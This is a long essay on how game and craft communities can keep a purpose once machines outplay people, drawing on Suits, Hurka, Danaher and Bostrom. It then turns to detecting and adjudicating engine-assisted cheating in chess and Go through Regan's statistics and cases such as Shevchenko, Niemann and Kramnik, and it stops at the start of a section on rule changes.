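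The sense that Go has lost its mystery rests partly on the mistaken belief that engines have solved the game. They have not, and Lantz thinks a full solution may be beyond any physically possible computer. The "predetermined answer" is therefore just the engine's current estimate. Coaches can explain this to members, but the explanation may not help much for someone who now checks every move against an engine.

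Income explains little about Lee's decision to retire. He had earned about 10 billion won (several million US dollars) in prize money, according to *'바둑 레전드' 이세돌, 100억 벌고 은퇴* (Han, 2026). Lower-ranked professionals had much less to fall back on and might give different reasons for leaving or staying. Go's finances also have a history separate from AI.

Two questions would sort many of these cases. The first is whether the member would take up the activity again as an amateur or as a professional. In 2024 Lee said yes to amateur play but was doubtful about professional play, which suggests that he had lost his sense of the profession's meaning more than his liking for the game. The second is whether the member would feel the same if a person, rather than a program, had overtaken them. It is better to ask why someone left before mentioning AI, because AI has become the obvious answer and members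 may give it instead of mentioning an unpaid fee or a bad back.

### Counting the people who left quietly

Reporters seek out Lee because he lost to AlphaGo, and Shin because he wins. Nobody asks the professional ranked 180th who stopped entering tournaments in 2018 and opened a café. Surveys of current members miss the same person. If a fraction L of members has left, and a reason applies to a share S of those who stayed and a share Q of those who left, the share among all of them is:

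(1 − L) × S + L × Q

Suppose 100 of an association's 400 members have left, and that 20% of those who stayed and 60% of those who left say the activity has lost its meaning. The share among all 400 is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%, but a survey of current members would show 20%.

To find out why members left, a community can telephone former members chosen at random from old membership lists. Even 30 calls help. If a reason applied to one leaver in ten and everyone answers candidly, the chance that none of the 30 mentions it is 0.9^30, or about 4%. So if nobody mentions income, it probably drove out fewer than a tenth of those who left.

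Counts of retirements can show whether departures rose, but small associations need several years of data. An association that normally loses five professionals a year will lose eight or more in about one year in eight by chance. Associations should also break the counts down by age, since otherwise a generation that was due to retire anyway would seem to be leaving because of the machine.

The number of new Go professionals is a poor measure of interest in the game. Go associations admit most of them through qualifying tournaments with a limited number of places, so the total can stay level even if the number of applicants halves. The number of applicants is a better measure, but in South Korea it has to be adjusted for a long fall in the number of children. The fairest comparison would be between applicants per thousand children of the right age and the same figure for an equally demanding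 activity that machines have not disrupted in the same way, such as competitive swimming.

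## Deciding what the activity is for

Until AlphaGo, the best Go professionals could justify their profession, and the schools, prize money and years of study behind it, by saying that they played the best Go in the world. An association that can no longer say this needs another reason for people to keep playing. Philosophers have offered several, and each rests on premises that a community can check against what its members want.

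### A footrace beside a car

An ordinary car can cover 200 metres faster than any sprinter, yet a car driving past the stadium does not spoil the race. Bernard Suits's definition of a game, from his philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978), explains why. Playing a game, in his short version, is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full version has three parts:

- A goal that people can describe without mentioning the game. In a race, it is to cross a line before the others do. Suits called this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game.
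- Rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. Runners may not drive or cut across the grass inside the track.
- Acceptance of those rules because they make the activity possible. The runners could find a quicker way to the line, but then they would not be racing.

The third part excludes people who are merely stuck with a slow method. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka describes a farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine. The farmer would use one if he could, so he is not playing a game. In the *New Statesman* (2019), Hurka points out that a mountaineer, by contrast, would turn down a helicopter ride to the summit.

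A car in a footrace reaches the line first but does not win, because winning requires getting there in a permitted way. Chess engines are a harder case because Stockfish makes only legal moves. To exclude engines on the same grounds, chess needs a rule that players must work out their own moves. This rule mattered less when no adviser could play better than the champion. Once a machine can, playing unaided becomes an obstacle that people choose to accept, and someone has to write the rule down and enforce it.

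In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Suits also distinguished winning from a person's reason for taking part, which he held was not strictly part of the game. Hurka imagines a golfer who plays only for money. The golfer still plays golf, because he accepts the rules in order to play it. Similarly, Anicker reports that one of the world's top chess players said during the 2024 Candidates tournament that he would not play if he couldn't make videos about his games afterwards. So Suits's definition shows that chess is still a game even though engines outplay people, but it doesn't show that anyone has a good reason to play.

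### Difficulty, play and struggle

Hurka's reason is that difficult things are worth doing. Applied to a surpassed activity, his argument runs:

1. Achieving something difficult is good in itself, even when the goal is trivial.
2. The rules of a good game make its goal difficult to reach.
3. A machine that plays better does not make the game easier for someone who plays without it.
4. Playing well is therefore still worthwhile.

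Hurka supports the first premise by asking why starting a successful business is an achievement and tying a shoelace usually isn't. He thinks the answer is mostly difficulty. To show how complexity adds value, he gives each goal a person reaches one unit, plus one more for every other goal that served as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth seven units. If instead one main goal depends on two others, and each of those depends on two more, the main goal is worth 7 units, the middle two are worth 3 each, and the last four are worth 1 each, for a total of 17. Hurka also holds that loving a good thing for what makes it good is itself good, so someone who loves the game because it is hard gains a further good.

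The third premise is true of someone who never looks at an engine, but less true of a professional who prepares with one. Suppose the engine supplies one of the two middle goals, such as a plan for the opening, and the two steps that lead to it. The player now reaches four goals unaided, worth 4 + 3 + (2 × 1) = 9 units. The engine has supplied three of the seven goals and removed nearly half the value. The numbers are only illustrative, and memorising an engine's opening is hard work too. But a community that defends its activity as an achievement has to care which parts its members did themselves.

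A community also has to decide what counts as difficult. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford measures difficulty by how intense the effort is and how long it lasts. By that measure, a beginner who struggles through a game may do something harder than a grandmaster who wins without much thought. Hurka's measure favours the grandmaster, whose plans are more complex. But he admits he can't say why people admire weightlifters and not the winners of pie-eating contests, so difficulty alone may not explain what people value.

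John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of Hurka's paper, thinks play is the main good in games and achievement is secondary. Four friends who have played bridge badly every Thursday for thirty years have achieved little by Hurka's measure, but they have had plenty of play. *Games and the Good Life* defends the view that both matter, which seems right for most clubs. Chatfield observes in *The Trouble with Losing at Chess* that few people learn chess because they want to be the best in the world.

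C. Thi Nguyen explains why such people still try to win. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), he argues that players often take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Someone who only wanted to win would look for weak opponents, but most people prefer an even match. Nguyen finds much of the value in how it feels to act well, such as when a player finds an elegant solution just in time. Hurka (2022), reviewing the book, agrees that games offer these worthwhile experiences, but doubts that the experiences explain as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does.

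A community can find out whether Nguyen or Hurka better describes its members. Nguyen is closer to the truth if they would be equally happy with an easier game that felt just as graceful, and Hurka is closer if they would feel cheated. On either view, a game is worth no less to two people absorbed in it because an engine elsewhere plays better.

### Who needs the result?

These arguments assume that nobody depends on what the players produce. Anicker's main distinction is between activities people value for the human participation itself and activities they value for an outcome. Chess is the first kind. Spectators identify with players because they can see that the players care about winning, and nobody believes that an engine does. He expects art, sport, religion, friendship and love to keep a place for people for the same reason. Radiology (diagnosing from X-rays and other scans) is the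 second kind, because what matters is whether the diagnosis is right.

The distinction works best when applied separately to each group involved, because the same work can matter to some people for its results and to others for the activity itself.

People value chess almost entirely as something to take part in, and hardly anyone needs the moves themselves. The exceptions are people who sell analysis, such as authors of opening books, and engines compete with them directly.

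In the 1820s, people bought plain cotton because they wanted cloth, and weavers made it because they needed the wage. Someone who weaves at home today could usually buy similar cloth for less, but has chosen the slow method. John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) that crafts in general are already nearly games, because machines can make the same objects more efficiently. He says that only the income some people earn from crafts stops them from being games outright. This is no consolation to the handloom weavers, who lost their living while their craft survived as a pastime, largely for other people.

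**Radiology** is valued for its results, however much radiologists enjoy reading scans. Danaher argues that if self-driving cars prove safer, a person who insists on driving puts others at risk for their own satisfaction. A radiologist who makes the machine's diagnoses less accurate would be doing the same. This applies only where tests show that the radiologist does make them less accurate, and patients may still want a person for other work, such as explaining a diagnosis. Radiologists could also compete at reading old scans, which would put no patient at risk, but a hospital would have no reason to pay them for it.

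**Mathematics** serves more than one purpose. An engineer who uses a theorem needs it to be true, no matter who proved it. Mathematicians also want to understand why it is true, and many enjoy the search. In 2025, Anicker listed certain branches of mathematics among the fields that might follow chess. Whether they also come to resemble chess socially depends on which of these purposes universities and funders pay for.

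### Truth, art and being first

Some players did want a result. Siegbert Tarrasch, a leading German chess master before the First World War, placed chess on the borderline between game, art and science. Anicker argues that people have since lost any leading role in the science. Rival schools used to compete over the principles of good play, and nobody could settle the matter. Now everyone studies with the same engines, and commentators who praise a move the engine dislikes often add that it is good "practically speaking". The objection can be put as an argument:

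1. Some members played to discover what was true about the game, or to make something whose beauty depended partly on its being right.
2. A machine now discovers more than they can, and can show that their best ideas were mistakes.
3. They have therefore lost their reason for playing, although the rules, the opponents and the struggle are all unchanged.

Suits, Hurka and Nguyen do not refute this. Lee Sedol understood what a game is, but he had learned Go as an art, and a stronger machine does undercut that purpose. Telling him that people still enjoy Go would not restore it.

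Hurka's account of knowledge is a partial reply. He thinks knowledge is worth more when general principles explain many particular facts, and worth little when the facts are unconnected, like the number of grains of sand on seven beaches. An engine outputs a recommended move and a number, so someone still has to work out the principle behind the move. A player can find that work satisfying for a lifetime. But its purpose is understanding instead of discovery, and a community that adopts that purpose should expect to lose some members who came to discover.

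Being first matters for a related reason. Hurka holds that a difficult activity is better in itself when it also brings about something good, which is why he thinks people should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. If pressing a button cured every disease, someone who practised medicine the old way could master the same skills but would not cure anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Similarly, a mathematician who proves a theorem that a machine has already proved does something hard but adds no new theorem, though a new proof may still explain more.

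Mathematicians have always risked having someone else solve their problem first. The risk grows if machines usually find the proof first, because it makes little sense to spend ten years on a problem that someone may solve with a machine next month. Chess has an easier solution, since a federation can keep a separate championship that people can still win. Mathematicians could keep a list of first human proofs, but it wouldn't restore the chance to tell the world something nobody knew.

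Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm have given this kind of loss a name. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, begin with Lee's retirement and define an achievement gap as a place where automation removes achievements that people used to have. Drawing partly on Bradford, they judge an achievement by four things:

- the value of what the person produces;
- how far the result is due to the person and not to luck;
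- what it cost in effort, time and commitment;
- whether the person acted voluntarily.

Automation threatens all of these except the last. Even people who supervise a machine may lose credit for what it achieves, because they may not do the key work themselves. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, did not work out its winning moves. Effort and sacrifice include preparation, so a professional runner's years of training count even if a beginner suffers more on the day.

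Lee is an awkward example for them. They regard his 18 titles as neither good nor bad for the world, but as evidence of excellence that deserves praise. Each title took as much effort after 2016 as before and was as much his own doing, so his achievements in contests between people were intact. AlphaGo lowered the value of what he produced only if part of it was knowledge of Go. Whether a champion has suffered an achievement gap therefore depends on what the champion thought the game was for.

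The main published reply, Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024), questions how much people lose overall. Scripter distinguishes the modest claim that automation removes some achievements from the stronger claim that it leaves people with fewer in total. The stronger claim needs evidence that the losses outnumber the gains, and he thinks Danaher and Nyholm don't supply it. He also argues that the worst cases, in which workers simply follow a program's orders, are better described as a loss of autonomy. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, also replying to Danaher and Nyholm, described "striving gaps", in which it no longer makes sense for people even to try to bring about a result that a machine will deliver anyway.

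A guild can test Scripter's point by listing the tasks its members were proud of ten years ago, who does each one now, and which new tasks have appeared. It should record names as well as totals, because what Go's late starters gained from engines doesn't make up for the standing that established professionals lost.

### Can games fill a life?

Danaher and Nyholm suggest four remedies: emphasising other rewards of work, such as skill and companionship; keeping a human touch in the product; giving credit to teams; and looking for achievement outside work. They acknowledge that each has a weakness. For instance, companionship and independence may feel hollow to someone whose remaining job is to staple paper.

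Danaher took the last remedy furthest in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He considered a future in which people merge with their technology, and rejected it partly because they would still have to work. He preferred a retreat into virtual worlds and games, according to the Dublin Review of Books. His chapter from the same year argues for a life of games in several ways, including this one:

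1. Mastering a craft for its own sake is a good way to live.
2. Economic pressure distorts craft, for example when makers sacrifice skill to mass production.
3. A life of games would remove that pressure and leave room for the craft.
4. People could therefore live as craftspeople best in a world of games.

The part about economic pressure is doubtful, since prize money and fees also gave professionals the time to become good. Danaher assumes that automation will make everyone comfortable and that something like a basic income will share out the proceeds, but no federation can promise its members that. He also concedes that players might start competing for fame instead of money.

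The most serious objection is that such a life would be thin, because people would leave discovery and the relief of suffering to machines and spend their days on things that, by Danaher's own definition, serve no larger purpose. He replies that there are many good lives and no clear ranking of them, that people may have a duty to step aside where they would only get in the way, and that the skills and friendships formed in games are real. These replies show that a life of games could be good, which Hurka accepts. They don't address his objection that it would lack the value of producing something the world needed.

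Boredom may be less of a danger. Christopher Yorke, a critic of Suits, argued that people with endless time would tire of games with a known solution, games of chance and even chess. Danaher answered on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), that a solution a machine can find may be beyond human players. People still play checkers years after Chinook's developers solved it, which supports his answer.

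Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from a more extreme "post-instrumental" case, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes the loss of jobs, a fairly shallow problem, from a deeper redundancy in which even exercise and study are pointless because technology can give people fit bodies and new knowledge directly. Bostrom is hopeful. He thinks that AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose, and that people's lives might have meaning because they love and appreciate good things, even if they produce none. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither shows how to weigh rich experiences against a loss of meaning nor defends his theory of meaning against its rivals.

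Bostrom expects people to go on climbing Everest, since climbers already refuse helicopters. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* doubts that sport would stay interesting if scientists understood it completely. If a computer could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year, there would be little point in holding the contest. This threat differs from being surpassed, because Stockfish can beat both finalists in a chess championship but cannot predict which of them will win. A community that values the contest should worry more about predictable results than about machines that play better.

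The review also describes one of Bostrom's odder proposals, that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climb a purpose beyond itself. The reviewer finds this gimmicky but sees a natural version in the World Cup, where a goal matters because millions of people care about it. As long as supporters stay, they can give players a reason to try that no engine affects.

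The charge of thinness applies much less to a chess club than to a proposal that whole societies should live this way, because nobody expects the club to fill a life. Most members also have families, and many do work that other people need. Their contentment is therefore weak evidence that people in a society without needed work would be content too.

### Choosing between rival purposes

Most communities contain people with several of these purposes. They can live together until a decision forces one to take priority.

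| Purpose | What it commits the community to | What it has to give up |
|---|---|---|
| A contest between people | Rules against machine help, and the means to enforce them | The claim that its champions play the best moves |
| Difficult achievement | Challenges suited to each level, and honest credit for what each person did | Some help that would improve the result |
| The struggle itself | Even matches, and a willingness to change rules that make games dull | Some traditions and comparable records |
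| Understanding | Teaching people to explain what the machine found | Credit for being first |
| The best result | Using whichever scores highest: person, machine or team | A guaranteed place for its members |

In correspondence chess, two of these purposes can conflict. Allowing engines suits players who want to find the best move, but players who want a contest then get almost nothing but draws. Banning engines would spoil the search for the best move, and the federation could hardly enforce the ban because people play from home.

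Separate events can also help. A Go association might run a championship for unaided players and a study group that works with KataGo, each with its own rules. This fails when one judge has to serve two purposes. If a weavers' guild awards its top prize for the most even cloth, its members are competing with power looms at what the looms do best. If the guild values the weaver's achievement, the judges need to know how the weaver made the cloth, and may have to prefer a piece that was harder to make, even if it has a visible flaw.

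Someone also has to pay for the activity, and sponsors may want something different from the members. A company that funds a title match for the drama will not necessarily fund a study group. Members can decide the purpose for themselves only when no outsider depends on the result. A chess club may vote to value a good fight over accurate moves, but a society of radiologists has no right to make accuracy secondary, because patients depend on its members' readings.

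## Keeping machine help out of human contests

Any modern phone can run an engine that plays better than the world champion, so a rule that players find their own moves depends on enforcement. People also have to believe that the rule works, because spectators lose interest in a game if they suspect that a phone chose the winning move, even if the winner was honest. Organisers have done harm both by ignoring cheating and by acting on accusations that nobody could prove.

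Contest organizers must define forbidden help, prevent it, detect it, judge the cases, punish the guilty and hear appeals. Each step affects the ones after it. A federation that lets players carry phones, for example, will later have to decide whether an honest player who often left the board was looking at one.

### Defining forbidden help

Players may study with an engine for months before a game, but may not ask it for a move during the game. Online play raises less obvious cases, such as opening notes on a second screen or a live broadcast that shows an engine's evaluation beside the board. Organisers who list these cases in advance avoid arguments about whether a player knew the rule.

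They also have to decide whether having a device is enough to punish a player. Arbiters at the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024 found a hidden phone at the venue, and learned that a cleaner had found another the day before. The organisers expelled the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko. Eight days after the discovery he admitted cheating, although his lawyers disputed that the second phone was his. Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* (2025) reproduces the appeal ruling.

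FIDE's Fair Play Commission investigated the case, and its Ethics and Disciplinary Commission judged it. Shevchenko's lawyers argued that he had only attempted to cheat and deserved a shorter ban. The Fair Play Commission replied that FIDE's code treats attempted cheating the same as cheating, because people caught with a device tend to deny using it and use is hard to prove. The judges first banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and let him keep his title. In August 2025 an appeal chamber also took away his title.

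### A league with nothing to win

A Go teacher's 2026 account suggests that cheating can be common even where there are no prizes. The teacher began working in 2020 for an online school that ran a practice league without prizes or ratings. Students were soon submitting better games than their teachers could have played, and in a few games both sides played the engine's top moves from beginning to end. The teacher now estimates that about half the students used an engine at least once, and that one in ten did so constantly.

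This is one teacher's estimate. The account includes no count of games, but it draws on confessions and interviews with many of the students. Most had not planned to cheat. They got stuck on an awkward move while an engine was already running on another screen, and they looked at it. Others didn't want to seem incompetent in front of the school, and some of them allowed themselves only moves that the engine rated nearly as good as its own.

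The teacher was most surprised that the students still thought of the games as theirs. They said they had kept artistic control and that the engine had helped them realise ideas they already had. The students had much less agency than they felt they had. Whatever they believed, they deceived their opponents, who had wanted to play a person. A coach could test the students' belief by giving them positions from their assisted games a few weeks later, without the engine, and seeing how often they found the same moves.

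Such players may not respond to a rule against cheating, because they don't see themselves as cheaters. An instruction to close all Go programs before the first move leaves less room for interpretation.

Simple obstacles may also work better than threats. The teacher reports that camera checks seemed to stop almost all engine use in the more prestigious online tournaments during the pandemic, although a determined cheat could have got round them. Warnings about fair-play committees had achieved little. This makes sense if most players who use engines start out of curiosity. But players may have behaved better in those tournaments because more was at stake, and the teacher would not have noticed cheats who fooled the camera. An organiser could test whether cameras reduce engine use by requiring them in randomly chosen rounds and comparing the moves with those from the other rounds.

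### Comparing a player with the engine

In chess, the main statistical method is that of Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo whose system FIDE uses. It compares how often a player chose the engine's favourite move with how often someone of that rating normally would. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. An engine analyses each position the player faced and scores the possible moves.
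2. A model based on millions of games estimates r, the probability that a player of that strength picks the engine's first choice in that position. It is high when one move is obviously best and lower when several are about equally good.
3. The analyst counts the actual matches, with m = 1 for a match and m = 0 otherwise.
4. The difference between actual and predicted matches, divided by its standard deviation, gives the score z:

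z = (Σm − Σr) / √(Σ r(1 − r))

A similar calculation measures how much the player's errors cost. The score of an honest player should follow the bell curve around zero.

Match rates differ less between strong and weak players than one might expect. *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (Regan, 2025) gives an expected rate of about 39% for a player rated 1400, 50% near 2100 and 61% at 2800. If a player rated 2100 makes 400 moves, with an even chance of matching on each, the model predicts 200 matches with a standard deviation of 10. A total of 230 matches would give a z-score of 3, which about one honest player in 750 would reach by luck.

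How often a player's moves match an engine's depends heavily on the difficulty of the positions. During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of cheating because over 80% of Kramnik's moves in one game matched those of the best engine of the time. According to ChessBase, Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of the moves were forced and that Kramnik's match rate on the rest was normal.

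Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player matches the engine on 20 of 25 moves. If every position offered an even chance of a match, the model would predict 12.5 matches, and z would be 3. But if 15 of the positions had one obvious move that players find 95% of the time, and the other 10 still offered an even chance, the prediction would rise to 19.25 and z would fall to 0.4, which is ordinary.

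Regan therefore uses two tests. A quick screening puts every player in a tournament on a common scale, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, but corrects only roughly for the kind of positions they faced. A full test models each position separately and takes hours per game. Players with high screening scores often get normal results on the full test, and Regan insists that only the full test should be used for statistical judgements. He has resisted making its results available on demand at tournaments because he doesn't want arbiters to rush.

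The method needs many moves. If help raises a player's match rate from 50% to 60%, z averages 2 over 100 moves and 4 over 400. Occasional help is harder to detect. The formula also only counts matches, so it cannot show whether they came at the decisive moments. *Chess Signatures of Play* proposes also considering the order of the moves. Chess websites have their own detection systems, but Oxera's *Computer move?* notes that they have not published the details. Secrecy makes the systems harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for accused players to challenge the verdicts.

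### How many accusations would be right?

A test that rarely makes mistakes can still accuse mostly honest people if cheating is rare. Let b be the share of players who cheat, d the share of cheats the test detects and f the share of honest players it wrongly flags. The share of accusations that are right is:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to 10,000 players, with a test that detects 80% of cheats. The last two rows use Regan's estimates of how common cheating is online and in person.

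| Players who cheat | False-alarm rate | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 200 (online, 1 in 50) | 0.1% | 160 | 10 | 94% |
| 1 (in person, 1 in 10,000) | 0.1% | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |

A small change in the false-alarm rate is enough to change whether most of the accused are guilty. The same test is also far less trustworthy at an in-person tournament than online. Regan's estimates come from his own experience and data, and nobody can check them directly because players who cheat without being caught don't report it.

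Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An honest player who takes part in 50 events, each with an independent 0.1% risk of a false alarm, has about a 5% chance of at least one. According to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, an honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 31,574 tests. Regan counts nearly 100,000 player results a year in FIDE events with prizes, so about three a year should reach that level by luck. In 2023 his screening gave the equivalent of a z-score of 5 to a player rated in the 1400s who scored only four points from nine games.

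Regan treats a z-score of 2.5 as the lowest that strongly supports other evidence, and 5 as the level at which statistics might be enough alone. To see why the two levels are so far apart, suppose cheats have an average z-score of 4. A threshold of 2.5 would catch 93% of them and flag 0.6% of honest players. If the discovery of a hidden phone has already put the probability of guilt at 50%, a score above 2.5 raises it to over 99%. For a player chosen at random at an in-person event, the same score raises the probability from 0.01% to about 1.5%. A threshold of 5 would flag only about one honest player in 3.5 million, but it would miss 84% of these cheats.

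Statistical tests may add no evidence even when a player has confessed. One of Shevchenko's games, taken by itself, scored above 2.5 on three of eight tests. The Fair Play Commission accepted that it could not pick out that game and ignore the rest, so it had no statistical evidence against him, but it said this did not clear him. A low score is weak evidence of innocence because the test misses many people who had only a little help.

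### Accusations that failed

In October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association suspended Hiroyuki Miura three days before he was due to challenge for the Ryuo, one of the game's top titles. Colleagues suspected him of using an engine because he often left the board and his moves resembled an engine's. Officially, the association suspended him for not filing a request for leave that officials said he had offered to take. Another player took his place in the match.

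In December an independent panel reported that it had found no evidence that Miura cheated. Specialists had found nothing on his phone or computers, and video contradicted a claim that he had left for half an hour during one game. The panel still thought the association had had little choice but to suspend him at the time. The association apologised and its president resigned. It reached a settlement with Miura in 2017, but he never got his title match back.

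A week before the suspension, the association had announced that players would have to lock away their phones and stay in the building during games. The rule took effect that December. If it had applied during the summer, Miura's absences from the board would have looked much less suspicious, so strict prevention can protect honest players too.

European Go had a smaller case in 2018, when the referee of an online team championship accused a player of using an engine, voided his results and banned him. The evidence was how closely his moves matched the engine's, and a lower match rate in his in-person games. Members of the community criticised the evidence as circumstantial and the analysis as careless. His team appealed and won, and he was officially cleared. The Go teacher believes that organisers came away expecting any accusation to lose them friends and then fail. If so, one badly prepared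 case made it harder to bring later cases, including sound ones.

### Carlsen and Niemann

Magnus Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis in September 2022, and withdrew the next day. The organisers searched players more thoroughly and delayed the broadcast of moves so that a helper outside could not follow the game live. Niemann admitted cheating online at 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. Later that month Carlsen resigned an online game against him after one move, then said he believed that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

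Chess.com, the largest chess website, reported in October that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but said it had no concrete evidence that he had cheated in person. The organisers in St Louis had asked Regan to examine Niemann's recent play. According to Time, Regan found it normal for someone of Niemann's rating but did not think this exonerated him, and was dismayed that Carlsen had accused Niemann without apparent statistical evidence. Regan also largely endorsed Chess.com's report, which concerned different games.

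Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million. In June 2023 a federal judge dismissed his antitrust claims and declined to rule on the rest, including defamation, which he could still take to a state court. The parties settled that August on undisclosed terms, before any court had decided whether the accusation was defamatory. Chess.com reinstated Niemann but stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in the St Louis game and said he was willing to play Niemann again.

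In December 2023 FIDE's judges fined Carlsen 10,000 euros for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. Players therefore had little guidance on how far they could go in hinting that an opponent had cheated, and this became an issue in the next major case.

### Kramnik and Naroditsky

From September 2023 Kramnik, a former world champion, regularly published statistics about online players whose results he found suspicious. Many of the statistics covered Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly event for titled players, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". His targets included Daniel Naroditsky, a popular American grandmaster and teacher, and the Czech grandmaster David Navara. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. Three weeks later FIDE's management complained to its own judges, who ruled on 3 July 2026.

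FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) sets out both sides of the dispute over Kramnik's claims, which the Fair Play Commission had asked several statisticians to review. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. Another expert applied Kramnik's own parameters to Chess.com's top 50 fast-chess players and found that their winning streaks were normal. Long streaks are less remarkable than they look, because someone who wins 90% of their games against weaker opponents should have about nine separate runs of 45 or more wins in 10,000 games.

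Kramnik answered that he studied streaks in which players did better than expected, and that the experts had misrepresented his method. He said he had asked for investigations and had not accused anybody, and that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored him. The judges accepted part of this. They decided that nobody could assess his method conclusively, because he had not fully disclosed it. They also found that he had offered FIDE his cooperation and that nothing had come of it. However, ChessBase's *FIDE statement on the situation involving GM Kramnik and GM Navara* (2025) reports that FIDE invited him that June to present his methods to a task force.

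They convicted him unanimously of bullying and of failing in his duty as a role model, and by two votes to one of making reckless or unfounded accusations of cheating. The majority held that a person can accuse someone of cheating without saying so outright, and that repeatedly naming players next to suspicious figures and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions was enough. Publishing his figures was not justified even if they warranted a private inquiry. The judges noted that operators of other detection systems do not publish data about named individuals.

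The chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed on the accusation charge. He argued, drawing on the 2023 ruling about Carlsen, that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation. He also thought Kramnik had acceptable grounds for suspicion, partly because other leading players had complained about cheating online. The majority replied in effect that general worries about online chess cannot justify naming particular people. That seems the better view, because the players Kramnik named had no hearing in which to answer him. Arfa's objection still matters for researchers, who need to know whether they can publish an unusual result, though they could avoid most of the risk by removing the names.

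Navara told FIDE that the accusations had led to panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Naroditsky's friends said he was obsessed with proving his innocence. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death without claiming that the accusations had caused it. Kramnik denies any link, and the ruling did not find one.

The commission had asked for a four-year ban and a 25,000-euro fine. The judges imposed a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, and twelve months of unpaid service to chess. They dismissed the charge that Kramnik had damaged FIDE's reputation. He says FIDE is punishing him for raising legitimate concerns, World Chess reported. His conviction is not yet final, because he has appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) reports that the court scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026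 and that Kramnik has said he is suing FIDE for about 675,000 dollars in damages.

The judges also criticised FIDE's handling of the case. Much of the conduct dated from 2023 and 2024, and they suspected that FIDE had acted mainly because of the distress after Naroditsky's death. A federation that tells players to use a confidential channel has to respond to the complaints it receives there and stop public accusations while it investigates. The judges also set aside some evidence because it was only web links, which can break or change. Anyone who may have to prove such a case should save dated copies of the posts.

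### Penalties and appeals

FIDE's code allows bans from one month to 15 years, and for life in exceptional cases, so players can hardly predict a penalty. Shevchenko's lawyers cited earlier players who had received one or two years without confessing or showing remorse. If confession earns no visible reduction, guilty players have little reason to confess. The Go school handled cheating more gently. Its teachers dropped dry hints that certain games were too good to review, and several students confessed in private. That suits a practice league but would be too lenient where a cheat has taken prize money from someone.

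A FIDE player has 21 days to appeal and must pay a 500-euro fee, which the Fair Play Commission doesn't pay when it appeals. In the Shevchenko case, the commission cited rules that make each side pay its own legal costs, whoever wins. Shevchenko asked for 10,500 Swiss francs towards his legal costs. An innocent player could therefore win and still lose several months' income. A federation that wants appeals to correct its mistakes could refund the fee and pay reasonable legal costs when an accused player wins.

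### What honest players pay

Fast improvers are at particular risk because official ratings lag behind their strength. By Regan's figures, the share of a player's moves expected to match the engine's rises by about 1.6 percentage points for every 100 rating points. Suppose a junior rated 1800 already plays like a 2200. Over 400 moves, or about a dozen games, she would match the engine on roughly 25 more moves than her rating predicts. Her z would average 2.5 without any cheating, which is enough to count against her if somebody also finds her behaviour odd. An analyst can avoid much of this error by first estimating her current strength from recent results. The Fair Play Commission said that Kramnik's targets included children as young as ten.

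Surveillance affects honest players as well as cheaters. Players give up their phones, pass through scanners, and in online events let a stranger watch them at home, often in a bedroom. One player received a one-year ban, which the Fair Play Commission said was for refusing a scan, not for cheating. A title match may justify such measures, but a friendly league should probably just use a camera on the board and hands, keep no recording unless someone complains, and ask parents before filming children.

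Testing flagged players a second time would clear most of the honest ones. In the table's second row, a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 80 cheats and 99 honest players. If the organiser says nothing publicly and tests all 179 again on new games, with the same error rates, the second test would flag 64 of the cheats and only one honest player. About 98% of the accusations would then be right. This works only if the errors in the two tests are independent. For the underrated junior they are not, because she would fail both tests for the same reason. She needs a different check, such as a few games under supervision. If she plays just as well there, the organiser should correct her rating and drop the case.

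## Changing the rules of play

A ban on engines during play leaves players free to use them beforehand. A grandmaster can spend weeks analysing one opening with Stockfish, memorise the best moves and play the first fifteen in a couple of minutes, while the opponent uses up time looking for replies. Part of the game then tests memory, and some of the moves come from the engine. Federations can't stop players studying this way at home, but they can change the rules so that it helps less.

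### How much there is to memorise

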